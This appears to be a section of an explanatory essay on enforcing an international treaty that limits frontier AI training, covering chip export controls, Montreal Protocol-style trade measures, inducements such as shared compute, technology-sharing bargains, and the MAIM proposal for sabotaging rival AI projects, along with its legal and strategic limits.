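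### When the rival joins the coalition

American export controls on China are a poor guide to what a coalition including both countries could do to a third state. China has a large chip industry of its own and strong reason to replace what the United States withholds. If China joined the coalition, its factories would also stop supplying outsiders.

Smuggling would also become harder. Epoch AI points out that selling smuggled chips isn't illegal within China, so American investigators get little help there. If the Chinese government accepted the treaty, it would have to search its own markets for missing chips. Members would also monitor each other's data centres, making it easier to learn whether an outsider was renting them.

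The purpose of the controls would change too. The United States uses them partly to keep its lead, and China couldn't end them by promising to limit its training runs. A coalition could offer to lift its restrictions on any state that joined and accepted inspections, which would give outsiders a reason to comply. If they expected the controls to stay in place whatever they did, they would have a reason to build their own chips.

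The United States has so far linked its chip controls to trade. In November 2025, BIS (2025) suspended for one year a rule that had extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Two months later, BIS (2026) allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100, to approved Chinese buyers. In November 2026, it tightened the rules on remote access. A government watching this would have reason to think that waiting or retaliating might get the controls lifted.

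Coalitions also have credibility problems, because every member's companies would like to sell what the others withhold. During the Cold War, Western countries and Japan coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba and a Norwegian firm still sold the Soviet Union advanced milling equipment that could help it make quieter submarine propellers. The United States learned of the sale only years later. A few suppliers control the most important steps in the AI supply chain, so members would have fewer companies to watch.

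MIRI's plan would also forbid members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved to a state outside the agreement to continue it would risk arrest, while those who stayed could get paid positions in safer work. These measures address a gap in chip controls, which don't stop a few experienced people from taking a great deal of knowledge abroad. The ban on assistance would be one of the plan's most intrusive measures. In the United States, a ban on teaching or publishing would face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment.

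### Restricting trade with non-parties

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty that used trade restrictions to encourage states to join. Its parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. In 1993 they also began to refuse products from non-parties that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, including many electronics, but decided this was impractical. A non-party could receive an exemption if it showed that it was obeying the treaty's limits.

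The earlier ten-state example shows how such measures can change participation. Each state that shows restraint gives up 3.5 and provides 1 to every state. Suppose an outsider also loses 0.5 for each member that stops trading with it.

| Existing members | Outsider gets by staying out | Outsider gets by joining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

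Without the trade measures, only four states would take part. With them, once a sixth state has joined, each remaining state is better off joining than staying out. The measures do little to help a coalition that never reaches six members, which is a reason to secure the first few large members before threatening other states with trade measures.

The example ignores what members lose when they stop trading. That loss can make a threat to stop trading less credible, since members may prefer to keep buying from a state that won't join anyway. Barrett argued that the Montreal measures avoided this problem because CFC production could easily have moved to non-parties. Blocking imports protected both the ozone layer and members' own industries, so members wanted to carry out the threat.

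The trade measures probably helped, but their effect is hard to measure because a threat that works does not have to be carried out. South Korea at first expanded its own CFC production, then joined in 1992, when its exporters faced exclusion from major markets. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but only after richer countries had agreed to pay for part of the transition. The new fund had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million available if China and India both joined. Substitutes for CFCs were also becoming cheaper. By 2009, every UN member had joined.

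MIRI proposes a ban on importing AI services from non-parties. Members would have a commercial motive to enforce it, as they did with the ban on CFC imports, because it would protect their own companies from cheaper competitors. World Trade Organization rules generally require WTO members to treat each other's services equally, but they contain exceptions for security and for protecting human life.

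AI differs from CFCs in two important ways. First, a model can spread without anyone selling a service. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's parameters, after which any company with suitable chips could run the model itself, and customs officers would have no shipment to stop. Second, an outsider may have a different motive. A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol mainly hoped to make and sell cheaper goods, and the trade ban took away much of that profit, but a government that wants superintelligence for military power would still get the main thing it wanted even if it never sold a subscription abroad.

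Broader sanctions could put more pressure on such a government, but they don't always change its decision. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for how the world can treat a state that pursues a dangerous technology. North Korea has become poorer under them but has kept its nuclear weapons.

### Giving outsiders a reason to join

Under MIRI's proposal, members could also use the coalition's monitored data centres for beneficial applications. Rich members would help poorer ones with expertise and money, and the first members would bear most of the early cost of monitoring. Scher and colleagues list security benefits as another possible inducement.

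Members can offer supervised compute as an incentive to join. A country that received its own chips could later put them to another use, but members can cut off its access to chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors could also check that the country wasn't using them for a forbidden run. Most countries are far from training frontier models themselves, so reliable access to current AI for medicine or education may be worth more to them than the right to attempt a run they can't afford.

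The power to withdraw access also makes the offer less attractive, because a hospital system that depends on American or Chinese data centres could lose its AI during an unrelated dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has partly addressed a similar worry about nuclear power by keeping a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019 for eligible countries whose normal supply breaks down. An AI coalition could likewise reserve some capacity in several countries to guarantee each member a share of compute that no single government could cut off.

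Inducements must be large enough to compete with what an outside state expects to gain from advancing its AI. They are likely to work best on states that want AI's economic benefits and worst on a state that is close to the frontier and thinks it can win the race.

### Sharing technology with a laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines what a leader can offer a rival of that kind. In its model, two states develop AI over many periods and accumulate knowledge, with progress depending partly on luck. New technologies bring immediate benefits but sometimes cause accidents that hurt both states, and the first state to reach "transformative" AI gains a large prize at the other's expense. In each period, the leader can share some of its discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue certain technologies.

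Regular payments will not persuade the laggard to stop, because stopping removes the threat that makes the leader pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laggard is 12 months behind and can threaten to race only while the gap is less than 18 months. If it stops work, the leader will be 18 months ahead after six months and will no longer need to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

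Sharing discoveries avoids both problems. If the leader hands over each discovery once it is 12 months old, the gap stays at 12 months. The leader knows the laggard can still race if the sharing stops. Both sides also save money, because the laggard doesn't have to repeat the leader's research or mistakes.

Whether this works depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When small advances bring little benefit, the leader can discourage the laggard from competing if it is far enough behind. When both small advances and the final prize are valuable, the laggard must also be close enough to threaten the leader and force a deal, but not almost level, because then it would presumably have too good a chance of winning to stop.

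Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can survive even if neither state can fully verify what the other is doing. The laggard has a reason to comply because it would otherwise lose further sharing, and the leader has a reason to keep sharing because the laggard could resume the race. A leader that hid its discoveries would often have to keep them out of its products too, so it would gain less from them. The result holds only under some conditions, including the right gap between the two states. The model doesn't express that gap in months, so we can't use it to determine whether China's lag of seven or eight months falls within it.

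Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think this help influenced countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, though they accept that alliances also restrained states. Some scholars believe civilian aid has helped spread weapons technology.

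The sharing model fits a ban on large training runs only loosely. In the model, the leader keeps advancing while the laggard holds back, so there are always new discoveries to share. Under the MIRI draft, everyone would stop large training runs, and members could share only existing AI, applications and safety research. Sharing also conflicts with chip controls, which work by keeping an outsider too far behind to race, because a sharing bargain works only if the outsider is close enough that its threat to race is real. Members could share safety methods and finished applications while withholding chips, but the outsider would then lose much of the leverage that makes the leader keep its side of the bargain.

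### Threatening to disrupt a project

If an outsider ignored every other measure, the MIRI draft would let members act against its AI project. The draft's "protective actions" apply to anyone credibly moving towards superintelligence, including a state that has legally withdrawn from the treaty. They begin with sanctions and escalate to cyber operations, then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy a project while trying to limit other damage.

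Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a related form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive attempt to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and then, if that failed, by striking data centres. Since every major power could do this to the others, none could expect to win by racing. They think this deterrence already exists to some extent. To make it more stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let others see more of what they are doing.

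MAIM needs no treaty, so it could in principle restrain states that would never sign one. But disruption alone may be a weak deterrent. Suppose an outsider gains 3 if its project succeeds and loses 1, the cost of the project, if others stop it. It will go ahead unless they have at least a 75% chance of stopping it. If being stopped also means losing trade and supervised compute worth another 5, a one-in-three chance is enough to deter it. So a state that already receives benefits from the coalition is easier to deter than one that has no such benefits to lose.

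Members would have to act on uncertain evidence. Mutual assured destruction relied on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike before the harm occurs. A large site could pass 10^24 FLOP within hours, so members might have to decide while the data centre was still under construction and its purpose was unclear. Suppose 2% of suspicious sites contain a dangerous project, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of these and 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 27% of the flagged sites would be dangerous. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of intelligence about weapons programmes that no longer existed.

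International law gives members little support against states that stay outside. Members may refuse to trade with an outsider unless they have promised to, because unfriendly acts are not illegal. They cannot justify otherwise illegal measures by citing a treaty the outsider never joined. The UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A training run is not an armed attack, so members claiming self-defence would have to argue that it posed an imminent threat comparable to one. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

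An attack can also make the problem worse. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor led the country to start a much more determined secret weapons programme. An AI project could recover faster than a reactor if its staff survived and copies of its work existed elsewhere.

The threat of attack is least credible against the states that matter most, because carrying it out could start a war. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating. It decided against an attack, although China did not yet have nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre today could start a nuclear war, so each government might doubt that the other would risk one over a suspected training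 run. Members could more plausibly threaten a small country, but that country might have a nuclear-armed ally.

A credible threat of attack works only if the outside state also believes that members will leave it alone if it stops training above the limit. Confidential verification could let the state show that it had stopped, but a government that feared an attack might refuse to reveal where its chips were.
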